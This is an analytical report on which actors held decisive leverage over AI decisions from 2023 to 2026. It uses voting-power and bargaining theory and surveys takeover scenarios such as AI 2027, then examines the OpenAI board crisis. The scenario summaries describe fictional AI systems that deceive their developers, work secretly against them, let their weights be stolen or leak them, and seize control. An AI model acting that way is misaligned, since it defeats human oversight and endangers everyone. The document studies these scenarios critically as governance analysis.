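# Who held decisive leverage in AI governance, 2023 to 2026

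## What decisive leverage means and how to test for it

AI governance consists of the laws, contracts and company decisions that determine how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of it has concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day, and the developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments, investors, cloud companies and chipmakers all have some power over these developers, which have some power over them in return.

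Takeover scenarios, which are detailed stories or forecasts of how AI systems might escape human control, usually depend on a choice by a handful of people, such as a company's leaders, a president or an oversight committee. Enough real decisions about AI were made from 2023 to 2026 to test whether they also depended on such people. "Power" is too ambiguous a term for this test. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the political scientist Riker (1964) compared five respected formal definitions, found at least four separate meanings among them, and admitted that his first impulse was to banish the word. This section uses five narrower terms instead.

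### Five terms

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. A mayor who signs building permits has this authority over every permit, including those the mayor has not read. A company's board has the authority to fire the chief executive, which is how OpenAI's board could vote Sam Altman out in November 2023.

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by what one can give, withhold or do instead. A bank that can call in a builder's loan has leverage over the builder's plans, even though it has no right to decide them. Robert Dahl, whose definition Riker discusses, measured this kind of power as the probability that B does something when A demands it, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. If the builder has a 30% chance of dropping the top floor without the bank's objection and a 90% chance with it, the bank's power over that decision is 0.6. If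 the builder would drop the floor regardless, the bank's power is zero.

A veto player is an actor who must agree before a rule or policy can change. Two people who jointly own a house are veto players over its sale. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) distinguishes veto players created by a constitution (in the United States, the president, the House and the Senate) from those created by party politics, such as the parties in a coalition government. A veto player can stop a change but cannot produce one alone. Tsebelis uses the term "agenda setter" for the actor who makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and who can therefore pick the outcome it likes best among those they would accept.

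An outside option is what a party gets if the two sides reach no agreement. A tenant who has been offered another flat can refuse a rent increase that a tenant with nowhere else to go has to pay.

An actor is pivotal if choosing differently would have changed the outcome, with the others' positions held fixed. If four friends plan a road trip and only one can drive, the driver is pivotal.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, but can also fit one without fitting the others. Riker imagines three voters who have equal chances of affecting the result and no means of affecting one another. Each has a third of the power if power means influence over the outcome. On Dahl's measure, none has any power, because none can affect the others. Conversely, the bank in the earlier example has plenty of leverage but no vote.

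### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

In a voting body it is tempting to read power straight off the number of votes. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, offered a better way to count. Imagine the voters joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order exactly one voter brings the total up to the number needed to win, and that voter is the pivot. A voter's power is the number of orders in which that voter is the pivot, divided by the number of orders there are. With *n* voters there are *n*! orders, so for voter *i*

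P(i) = m(i) / n!

where m(i) counts the orders in which *i* is the pivot. The shares always add up to one.

In a company where shareholder A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, a motion needs 51 votes to pass. The three shareholders can join in support of the motion in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, **99**, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, **51**, 100 | C |
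| B, A, C | 49, **99**, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, **100** | A |
| C, A, B | 1, **51**, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, **100** | A |

A has 4/6 of the power, and B and C have 1/6 each. B has 49 votes and C has one, but they have equal power because A needs one partner to win and either will do, while B and C together have only 50 votes, which is not enough to win.

Riker also applied a rival method to the same weights, one that credits every member of the coalition at the moment it wins instead of only the last to join. This gave A, B and C shares of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. B and C tie under both methods, but the size of A's lead depends on which one is used.

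Shapley and Shubik warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended. They also noted that when a company has two equally large shareholders, the small shareholders have more power per share than the large ones. The warning applies to any body with weighted votes, including the Council of the European Union, where population counts as well as the number of states. Their index of voting power ignores members' opinions, however. It treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, although in real committees some members will hardly ever join the same side. The index is therefore a poor guide to who decided a particular vote, even though it is a good guide to what the rules make possible.

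### Why the last signature may decide nothing

For a past decision, the test from the definition above is whether the result would have changed if one person had chosen differently and everyone else had stayed where they were. Who signed last often has no bearing on the answer.

If a committee of nine needs five votes to carry a motion and it passes 5 to 4, each of the five is pivotal, regardless of who voted last, because the motion would have failed without that vote. If it passes 7 to 2, no single member is pivotal, although any three of the seven acting together would have been. A contract that needs three signatures has three pivotal signatories, whatever order they sign in. When an American president signs a bill that two-thirds of both chambers are ready to pass over a veto, the president signs last but changes nothing except perhaps the date the bill becomes law.

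More than one actor can therefore be pivotal in the same episode, so an account that credits an investor and another that credits a regulator can both be right. In the phrase "positions held fixed", a position includes what a person stood ready to do. If a second lender was waiting to replace the first, the first lender's refusal would have changed little except who made the loan.

### What a better alternative is worth

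Many decisions about AI are made by bargaining rather than voting. The standard model, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), measures each side's gain relative to what it would have without a deal. It assumes that neither side accepts a deal if another would leave both better off, that equally placed bargainers do equally well, and that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Under these conditions, the solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. When the sides can settle up in money, both gain the same amount.

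Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each has an outside option worth 10. An agreement creates 80 more than they would have separately. If they split that surplus equally, each ends up with 50. If the first party's outside option rises to 60, the surplus falls to 30, each gains 15, and the split becomes 75 to 25. The second party's share has halved even though its own outside option hasn't changed.

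In general, if the two parties' outside options are worth *a* and *b*, the first party gets (100 + *a* − *b*) / 2. It gains 5 by improving its own outside option by 10 or by worsening the other party's by 10. If *a* + *b* is more than 100, no deal is possible.

Nash assumes that both bargainers are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that neither can hurt the other without the other's consent. These are strong assumptions, and the last one fails when one bargainer is a government, because a government can ban a sale or cancel a contract on its own. The arithmetic is still useful if we remember that a party's opponent may be able to damage its outside option. In practice, most outside options can't be quantified, so the model is safest for predicting the direction of change. When a party's outside option improves, the terms should move in its favor.

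### Tracing causes in a single case

Calling someone pivotal is a claim about what would have happened without them, which no document can record directly. Political scientists investigate such claims through process tracing, the close study of events within one case to find out which of several possible causes was at work. *Process Tracing*, a standard text by Bennett and Checkel, gives the example of fifty dominoes lying flat on a table. The first may have knocked down the rest, somebody may have bumped the table, or the wind may have blown them over. Each explanation predicts different traces, such as a series of clicks or a particular arrangement of the fallen tiles. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them, testing the favoured explanation as strictly as the others.

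In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts evidence into four tests according to what it can prove. Suppose a ministry drops a planned reporting rule a week after an AI company's chief executive visits the minister, and the hypothesis is that the visit caused the decision.

- A **straw in the wind** makes the hypothesis a little likelier. The minister had praised the company in a speech.
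- A **hoop test** can eliminate the hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If officials had already settled on dropping the rule before the visit, the visit did not cause the decision. If they settled on it afterwards, the hypothesis survives, and that is all.
- A **smoking gun** can confirm the hypothesis, though its absence does little harm. An email from the minister's office that evening tells officials to drop the rule because of what the visitor threatened.
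- A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single pieces of evidence that good are rare, and investigators usually have to build the equivalent out of several weaker ones.

The same clue can count as a hoop test or a straw-in-the-wind test, depending on what the investigator already believes. Collier added in 2019 that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. For example, the minister may have feared the company and also lacked the votes in parliament.

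The order of events can rule out many explanations, which is why Collier suggests starting with a chronological list. Documents from the time are usually more trustworthy than later recollections because their writers did not yet know the outcome, but they still need scrutiny. Bennett and Checkel advise asking who was speaking, to whom, and what they stood to gain. A private remark is different evidence from a public one, and an admission against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence than a boast. They also warn that sources that look independent may all trace back to one or two people with a motive. This is a real danger with boardroom stories, where five newspaper accounts can rest on the same participant.

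Participants' own accounts of their influence are especially unreliable. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes a persistent mismatch between lobby groups, which claim impact, and officials, who insist that nobody influenced them. Lobbyists have clients to keep, and officials have a reputation for independence to protect. Memory distorts these accounts further, because people fit past events into a neat story and mix in what they learned later.

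In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler took earlier interviews with 776 American lobbyists about 77 policy proposals and compared the answers with what happened to each proposal. When their side had lost, lobbyists still reported in 32% of answers that the client had achieved most or all of its objectives. Lobbyists who had higher incomes, lived in Washington or had worked in Congress were the most likely to overrate their success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs. Some of that 32% may be justified, because a group can lose the vote and still have prevented something worse, which Dür counts as real influence. Even so, the figure is high enough to be a good reason to discount people's accounts of their own success.

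Winners in general enjoy a further advantage. Those who come out on top often control the records, and can choose which ones outsiders see.

Analysts can also underestimate influence, because a lack of visible lobbying is only weak evidence that nobody had any. Some groups play down their influence to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Others barely need to lobby, because officials guess what they would object to and never propose it.

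### The four questions and the episodes

Every episode between 2023 and 2026 faces the same four questions:

1. Who had formal authority over the decision?
2. Whose different choice would have changed the result?
3. What outside options did each side have?
4. Did the result last?

The fourth is there because a victory that is reversed within months is worth less than it first appeared. Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when a system has more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. A rule that needed the agreement of many veto players is therefore hard to pass and hard to repeal, while a decision that one official can make alone can usually be undone by the next person to hold the office.

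The main episodes, in order:

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety, with reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- **17–22 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returns.
- **November–December 2023:** France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models, and EU negotiators then agree on the AI Act.
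- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **April 2025:** China imposes export controls on several rare earths, and Washington requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and Meta refuses to sign.
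- **July 2025:** Nvidia announces that Washington will license H20 sales to China after all.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a second California bill on frontier models.
- **9 October 2025:** China announces wider controls on rare earths.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes a corporate restructuring under a new agreement with Microsoft.
- **30 October 2025:** Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in South Korea and agree on a trade truce.
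- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 chip to China.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **February 2026:** The Pentagon and Anthropic break over the military uses that Anthropic's contract terms forbid.

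## Whom AI takeover scenarios expected to decide

In most AI takeover scenarios written since 2014, the leaders of a single AI project could still prevent the takeover. In several written since 2024, the US president could too. In a few others, competition across the whole economy causes the takeover, so no one person's decision matters much.

### One project or a whole economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might build an AI far more capable than themselves and then lose control of it. He asked whether one "project", which could belong to a company, a government or several governments together, could get so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. He thought a government might nationalise a promising project at home, and steal or destroy one abroad.

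The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which a chief executive and a secret team inside a company build a superintelligent system, use it to make money and then to gain influence over media and politics, and end up running the world. They keep control of their AI throughout, so the story is about a takeover by a company. A later chapter covers AIs that break free.

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover also centres on one company, the fictional Magma, which trains a model named Alex and puts it to work on research. Cotra explicitly assumed, among other things, that developers race one another and make only fairly obvious safety efforts. The essay therefore describes what would follow if a company behaved this way, and leaves open whether somebody else could make it behave differently.

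Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a single system would surprise its creators and quickly overpower everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two other kinds of failure. Society may get better at pursuing whatever it can measure and drift slowly into catastrophe. Training may also produce systems that try to expand their own influence, until they dominate and things suddenly break down. Voters, managers and officials keep their formal authority at the start, but nobody formally decides on the outcome.

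In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply change their minds after delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would no longer have another way to get that work done, the AIs would be powerful enough to stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world (most of them AIs by then) would oppose going back.

Andrew Critch's *What multipolar failure looks like* (2021) describes a similar scenario in which companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because those that do so outcompete the rest. The resulting network of automated companies ends up using resources that people need to live. Nobody in this scenario has decisive leverage, because a chief executive who refused to automate would lose the business to a competitor and the network would grow anyway.

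### The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*

By 2024 some writers expected Washington to play a much larger part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint project with AI developers and the big cloud companies. He treated China mainly as a rival that steals secrets, but wanted Washington to offer it a deal once the American lead was secure.

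Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published a year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. It correctly predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, but it ends before any takeover because Kokotajlo "chickened out" of going further, as he put it when announcing *AI 2027*. That later scenario (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two others, does reach the end. It follows a fictional developer, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

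In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and uses them to speed up its own research. It briefs the government in February 2027 because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Officials suggest nationalising the company, but the President listens to tech industry advisers who oppose the idea and settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon.

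By September, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The safety team finds signs of this and asks the company's leaders to stop using the model until the team knows more. They hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already getting nervous, expands the Pentagon contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

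*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on a vote by the committee overseeing the AI system Agent-4. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, whose successors deceive their users, gain control of the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then catch Agent-4 lying, the company shuts it down, and people, or at least the committee's members, stay in control.

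Two of the ten members would have to change their votes to turn one result into the other. If a tie is enough to stop Agent-4, one changed vote will do, and each of the six who voted to continue is pivotal. AI 2027 attributes the decision to slow down to immense public pressure as well as the members' own fears. Much of that pressure comes from the leak, so the whistleblower may also be pivotal, despite having no vote.

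The President's power also has limits in the slowdown ending. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Under it, the President shuts down five competitors' AI projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the plan works because the competitors' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. If they resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", so the chief executives have enough leverage to bargain for these roles even though the President has the formal authority.

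### The supporting cast

Many other people try to influence OpenBrain over the course of the story, and most of them act too late or know too little.

| Actor | What they do | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's employees | Protest when the White House considers replacing the chief executive | The chief executive stays |
| Rival US developers | Push for rules that would slow OpenBrain | The President sides with OpenBrain |
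| Congress | Sends out subpoenas after the leak; passes payments for displaced workers in the slowdown ending | The Oversight Committee still decides what to do with Agent-4 |
| Britain | Has an agreement to see models before deployment | OpenBrain reads "deployment" as public release and shows it nothing of the internal models |
| European leaders | Accuse Washington of creating a rogue AI and hold summits demanding a pause | Neither ending includes the pause they demand |
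| The Pentagon | Buys cyber, data analysis and research services from OpenBrain | Its contract becomes the government's means of control |
| Investors | Put billions into start-ups and, in the race ending, trillions into new factories | The boom speeds up |
| Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC | Makes more than 80% of American AI chips | Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan |

AI 2027 mentions OpenBrain's board of directors only in a comparison. It says that the company's staff, who can barely follow what their AIs are doing, now relate to them roughly as the board relates to the company. This implies that boards have little grasp of what their companies do, a view that may be informed by experience, since a former OpenAI employee led the team that wrote the scenario.

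*AI 2027* explains its treatment of Congress and the courts in a note that describes both as slow, as divided or inclined to defer to the President, and as "too out of the loop". The last reason is important to the plot. When OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, an earlier model, only 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials are cleared to know what it can do. The officials come from the White House, the AI Safety Institute, the departments of defence and energy, and the cybersecurity agency, and none of them work for Congress. The EU doesn't know either, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. A legislator or regulator may have leverage over a company but be unable to use it on a decision the company has kept secret.

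The same note mentions US states only as a nuisance whose laws the White House could override. In exchange for keeping the President informed, OpenBrain hopes to get that favour along with less red tape, help with security and perhaps even action to slow down its competitors. So the White House isn't simply OpenBrain's regulator, since each has something the other wants.

### China as thief, racer and rejected partner

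China spends much of *AI 2027* racing the United States. Its spies steal Agent-2, its government moves most of the country's AI research into one collective, and its hawks talk about blockading or invading Taiwan. But China also wants a deal, earlier and more strongly than the United States does. In August 2027 it approaches American diplomats without success. In the race ending, its leader later offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause AI development, partly out of real fear that the AIs are working against people. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the United States should stop when it is winning, and the President agrees with them.

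What each side expects without a treaty explains the refusal well enough. At that stage China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and American companies have about 70%. China expects to lose without a treaty and the President expects to win, so China has the more urgent reason to sign. The President is wrong about how well the United States would do without a treaty, because everybody loses if it "wins" with Agent-4's successor.

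In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead for a while, but the US and China don't sign a treaty at first because each worries about looking weak and doubts that it could catch the other cheating. They sign one in mid-2028, after their AIs have done the real negotiating. In the race ending, the AIs also negotiate a treaty, but they design it for their own benefit.

In a strategy paper on superintelligence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave rival states much more leverage. They argued that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that the threat of sabotage can deter everyone from trying. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat strengthens the rivals' bargaining position by worsening what the other state can get without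 an agreement.

The disagreement with *AI 2027* is largely about how well sabotage works. In the scenario, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, but China has already isolated its main data centre from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. In the slowdown ending, cyberattacks and the fear of them slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and by 40% later, which hinders the company but falls well short of stopping it. If a few attacks could reliably disable a giant data centre, threatening them would give China much more leverage, and the President would have to take the offer of a treaty seriously.

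### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about a single company, Galvanic, whose model, Sable, escapes and destroys humanity. They claim to know how a real takeover would end, but not how it would unfold. Because they think people would have little chance once such a system exists, they leave the decisive choice to governments, which they urge to ban the technology by international treaty before anyone builds it.

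The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, included more actors in its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. Money also influences events more than in *AI 2027*. Some executives want more time to fix their models, but they lose the argument to others who say that without early revenue and investment they won't be able to pay for more energy and computing.

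After one of the resulting products causes four deaths in a hospital, Congress passes a law requiring developers to give the Department of Energy the weights of their frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for testing. It also sets aside $1.5 billion for safety research. When later tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably working against its makers, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, then has most of the company's compute sold to a competitor.

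OpenBrain obeys, but the order doesn't end the danger, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later leaks its own weights online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries that fear American dominance. Governments with no frontier developer of their own then matter a great deal, because each can decide whether to run the model. But the AI Futures Project lists a somewhat more competent US government among the scenario's starting assumptions, so the new law illustrates what could happen if Washington reacts better and isn't a forecast that it will.

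The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes further and recommends a course of action, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains that the new scenario assumes America makes only good choices, but requires every other country to behave believably. The scenario treats China's agreement as plausible because China also worries about losing control of AI and, being behind, would do better with a tie that both sides can verify than by racing.

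Chip suppliers are essential to this plan, though they have no say in it. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. In Alexander's summary, the two governments tell these companies to sell to licensed customers, and send inspectors. The plan estimates that the governments could also track down 98.5% of the chips already in use. All other countries join later as observers with little or no vote, which Alexander calls a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary.

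A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought politics was the plan's weak point. The plan seems to require that by 2028 American leaders see AI much as safety researchers do and regard it as inseparable from relations with China. If they did, the commenter asked, why wouldn't they take over the companies rather than leave the technology in private hands? Aschenbrenner would presumably have sympathised with this objection. Kokotajlo defended the plan in Axios' *First look* (2026) by arguing that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

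The group still tries to persuade legislators. One of its members testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project announced that it once again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI rapidly speeding up AI research.

Other writers do not assume a particular number of leading developers. The five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The more concentrated development is, the more the outcome depends on the few people who run the leading projects.

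### Forecasts and storytelling choices

Not every feature of these stories is a prediction. *AI 2027* centres on one fictional company, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling out a real one, although it does expect a clear leader. It describes a particular type of Pentagon contract to be specific, and claims no confidence in that detail. It also leaves out many of OpenBrain's product releases for brevity.

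The 6–4 vote looks like another such choice. AI 2027 treats the race ending, which was written first, as the most plausible, and the other ending as the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. A close vote lets the same story lead to either ending. The margin is not evidence of how a real committee would divide. AI 2027 describes the better ending as muddling through with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

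The takeaways from *AI 2027* include a forecast that secrecy will leave little oversight of "pivotal decisions made by a small group of AI company leadership and government officials".

AI 2027's treatment of investors and cloud companies is harder to classify. It argues that Congress is too slow, but it doesn't argue that investors are too weak and just gives them very little to do. According to a note to the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has its 20% of the world's compute "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider", yet the provider plays no part in the decision about Agent-4. A company that controls the machines a developer depends on could plausibly have a lot of leverage over it, so this omission is worth testing even if it was made only to keep the plot manageable.

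The way people develop scenarios may also favour certain actors. *AI 2027* drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a comparable exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Players meet under a simulated National Security Advisor, discuss options that their staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the President. This is a sensible way to find out how the White House might handle a crisis, but it can't show whether the White House would be the one to decide, because the organisers assumed that when they designed the exercise.

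### Seven assumptions to test

Together, the following seven assumptions describe how power is usually divided in takeover scenarios with identifiable decision-makers. Few of these writers hold all seven, and some of their scenarios contradict one or more.

1. **The leaders of the top AI developer decide how fast to build and what to deploy.** Cotra assumes something close to this, and *AI 2027* predicts it until officials join in. Christiano and Critch put the pressure of competition in the leaders' place.
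2. **A governance body that takes safety seriously can stop a company's leaders.** The slowdown in *AI 2027* depends on this, although company leaders sit on the committee themselves.
3. **The US government acts as one body under the president and can take charge of a developer when it chooses.** Aschenbrenner predicts such a takeover, while *AI 2027* makes it depend partly on the consent of chief executives.
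4. **Congress, the courts and US states act too late or too weakly to change the outcome.** The authors of *AI 2027* argue for this explicitly in the case of Congress and the courts, but Congress does pass a significant law in their group's 2026 scenario about competing AIs.
5. **Investors, cloud companies and chip suppliers provide money and machines without dictating what developers do with them.** This rests more on omission than on argument. In the 2026 scenario about competing AIs, the need for revenue and investment already pushes developers to release models early.
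6. **Allied governments and foreign regulators, including the EU, have little effect on American developers.** In *AI 2027* they fail mainly because OpenBrain keeps them uninformed.
7. **China races and steals more than it bargains, and it cannot force Washington to change course.** Hendrycks and colleagues reject the second half, and *AI 2040* is built on the hope that China will bargain.

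## How OpenAI's board lost to the chief executive it had fired

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but no means of enforcing the decision. Four directors dismissed him, and a law firm that later reviewed the case found that they had acted within their discretion. Within five days they reinstated him, and three of the four left the board. The case is a counterexample to an assumption often made in takeover scenarios, that a governance body can stop a company's leaders by voting to do so.

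### A board that nobody could vote out

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit kept control. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, it wholly owned a management company, which controlled the business in which investors and employees held stakes. Those stakes gave them a share of the profits but no vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no board seat, but its contracts required its approval for some corporate changes.

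When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that the nonprofit governed all its activities and that the independent directors held no equity. One of them, Tasha McCauley, later testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote the directors out, but at OpenAI only the directors could choose directors, so anyone who wanted a different board had to persuade the existing one to resign.

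Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held two of the board's six seats. The others belonged to the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so these four could fire Altman without Brockman's support only if they all agreed.

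In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It did not seem feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. The independent directors (most likely D'Angelo) had requested the memo, and Sutskever sent it to the three of them as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

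Most of the detailed evidence about what followed comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk lost in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the case made private messages and sworn testimony public. Nearly everyone who testified had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, and Satya Nadella testified as chief executive of Microsoft, another defendant. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Musk's side selected many of the exhibits, but the texts and emails from that week are still the best evidence available.

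### From Friday to Tuesday

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they were making her interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday they met Altman on a video call, where Sutskever told him he was fired, according to Brockman's account, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023). GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft learned 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, when Murati phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

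The directors' public statement gave one reason for firing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and included no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, expecting him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a handful of other researchers.

By 7:42 on Saturday morning Altman was on a call with the board. He testified in 2026 that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", as the Daily Journal reported. A text to Nadella confirms the call but not who proposed what. The directors did not act as if they had already given in, because that weekend they discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had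 approached the other first. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray the mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of a charter written to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company, but it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs were at risk. The staff quoted it back at the board two days later.

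On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would be joining Microsoft with some of their colleagues. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported on Monday morning that the two men "now work for Microsoft", but they never joined the company.

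On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, unless the directors appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and all resigned. More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when the first reports appeared, including FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Over 95% eventually signed. Sutskever was among them, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

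The three independent directors still had a majority on Monday after Sutskever's much-noticed reversal, because the board had only four members with Altman and Brockman gone. They no longer needed his vote, which had been pivotal on Friday. Losing his support still hurt them, because he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and the only one with a scientific reputation among its researchers.

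On Tuesday, 21 November, Altman and the directors agreed on a new board, which OpenAI announced late that night, Pacific time. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What each side could fall back on

The directors had the same formal authority on Tuesday as on Friday, but what each party would be left with if they failed to agree had changed a great deal.

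| Pacific time | The board | Altman and the staff | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, noon | An intact company under Murati | For Altman, a start-up or a job with a rival; for staff, their present jobs | Its existing contracts, with OpenAI under Murati |
| Friday night | The same company without Brockman and several senior researchers | For Altman, a start-up with a ready-made team | The same contracts, with a partner losing key people |
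| Saturday, 8:25 p.m. | Murati, or perhaps a merger with Anthropic | A Microsoft subsidiary that exists on paper | A laboratory of its own, for about $25 billion |
| Sunday night | Shear, whom the staff had not asked for | A public job offer to Altman, Brockman and colleagues | The same laboratory, with leaders announced |
| Monday and Tuesday | A company with perhaps 40 employees | Jobs at Microsoft for everyone | Most of OpenAI's staff, at the same price |

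The $25 billion was Microsoft's own estimate, which Nadella confirmed in a deposition. It included the cost of matching employees' pay and unvested equity.

In Nash's bargaining model, changes like these should shift the terms far in Altman's favour, but not entirely, because everyone still did better with a deal than without one. Altman wanted to run OpenAI rather than a division of Microsoft. Nadella called hiring the staff "definitely not my preferred thing", and thought the worst outcome would be for them to go to a competitor. The directors could still refuse to resign. Most of the staff would then have gone with Altman, and the board would have kept the company's name, its contracts and very few employees. That threat gave the directors some leverage, though carrying it out would have wrecked the organisation they were responsible for.

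### Five explanations for the defeat

Employees' loyalty to Altman came before Microsoft's offer, so the offer did not start the revolt. The first resignations came on Friday, a day before Smith had a subsidiary ready, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign.

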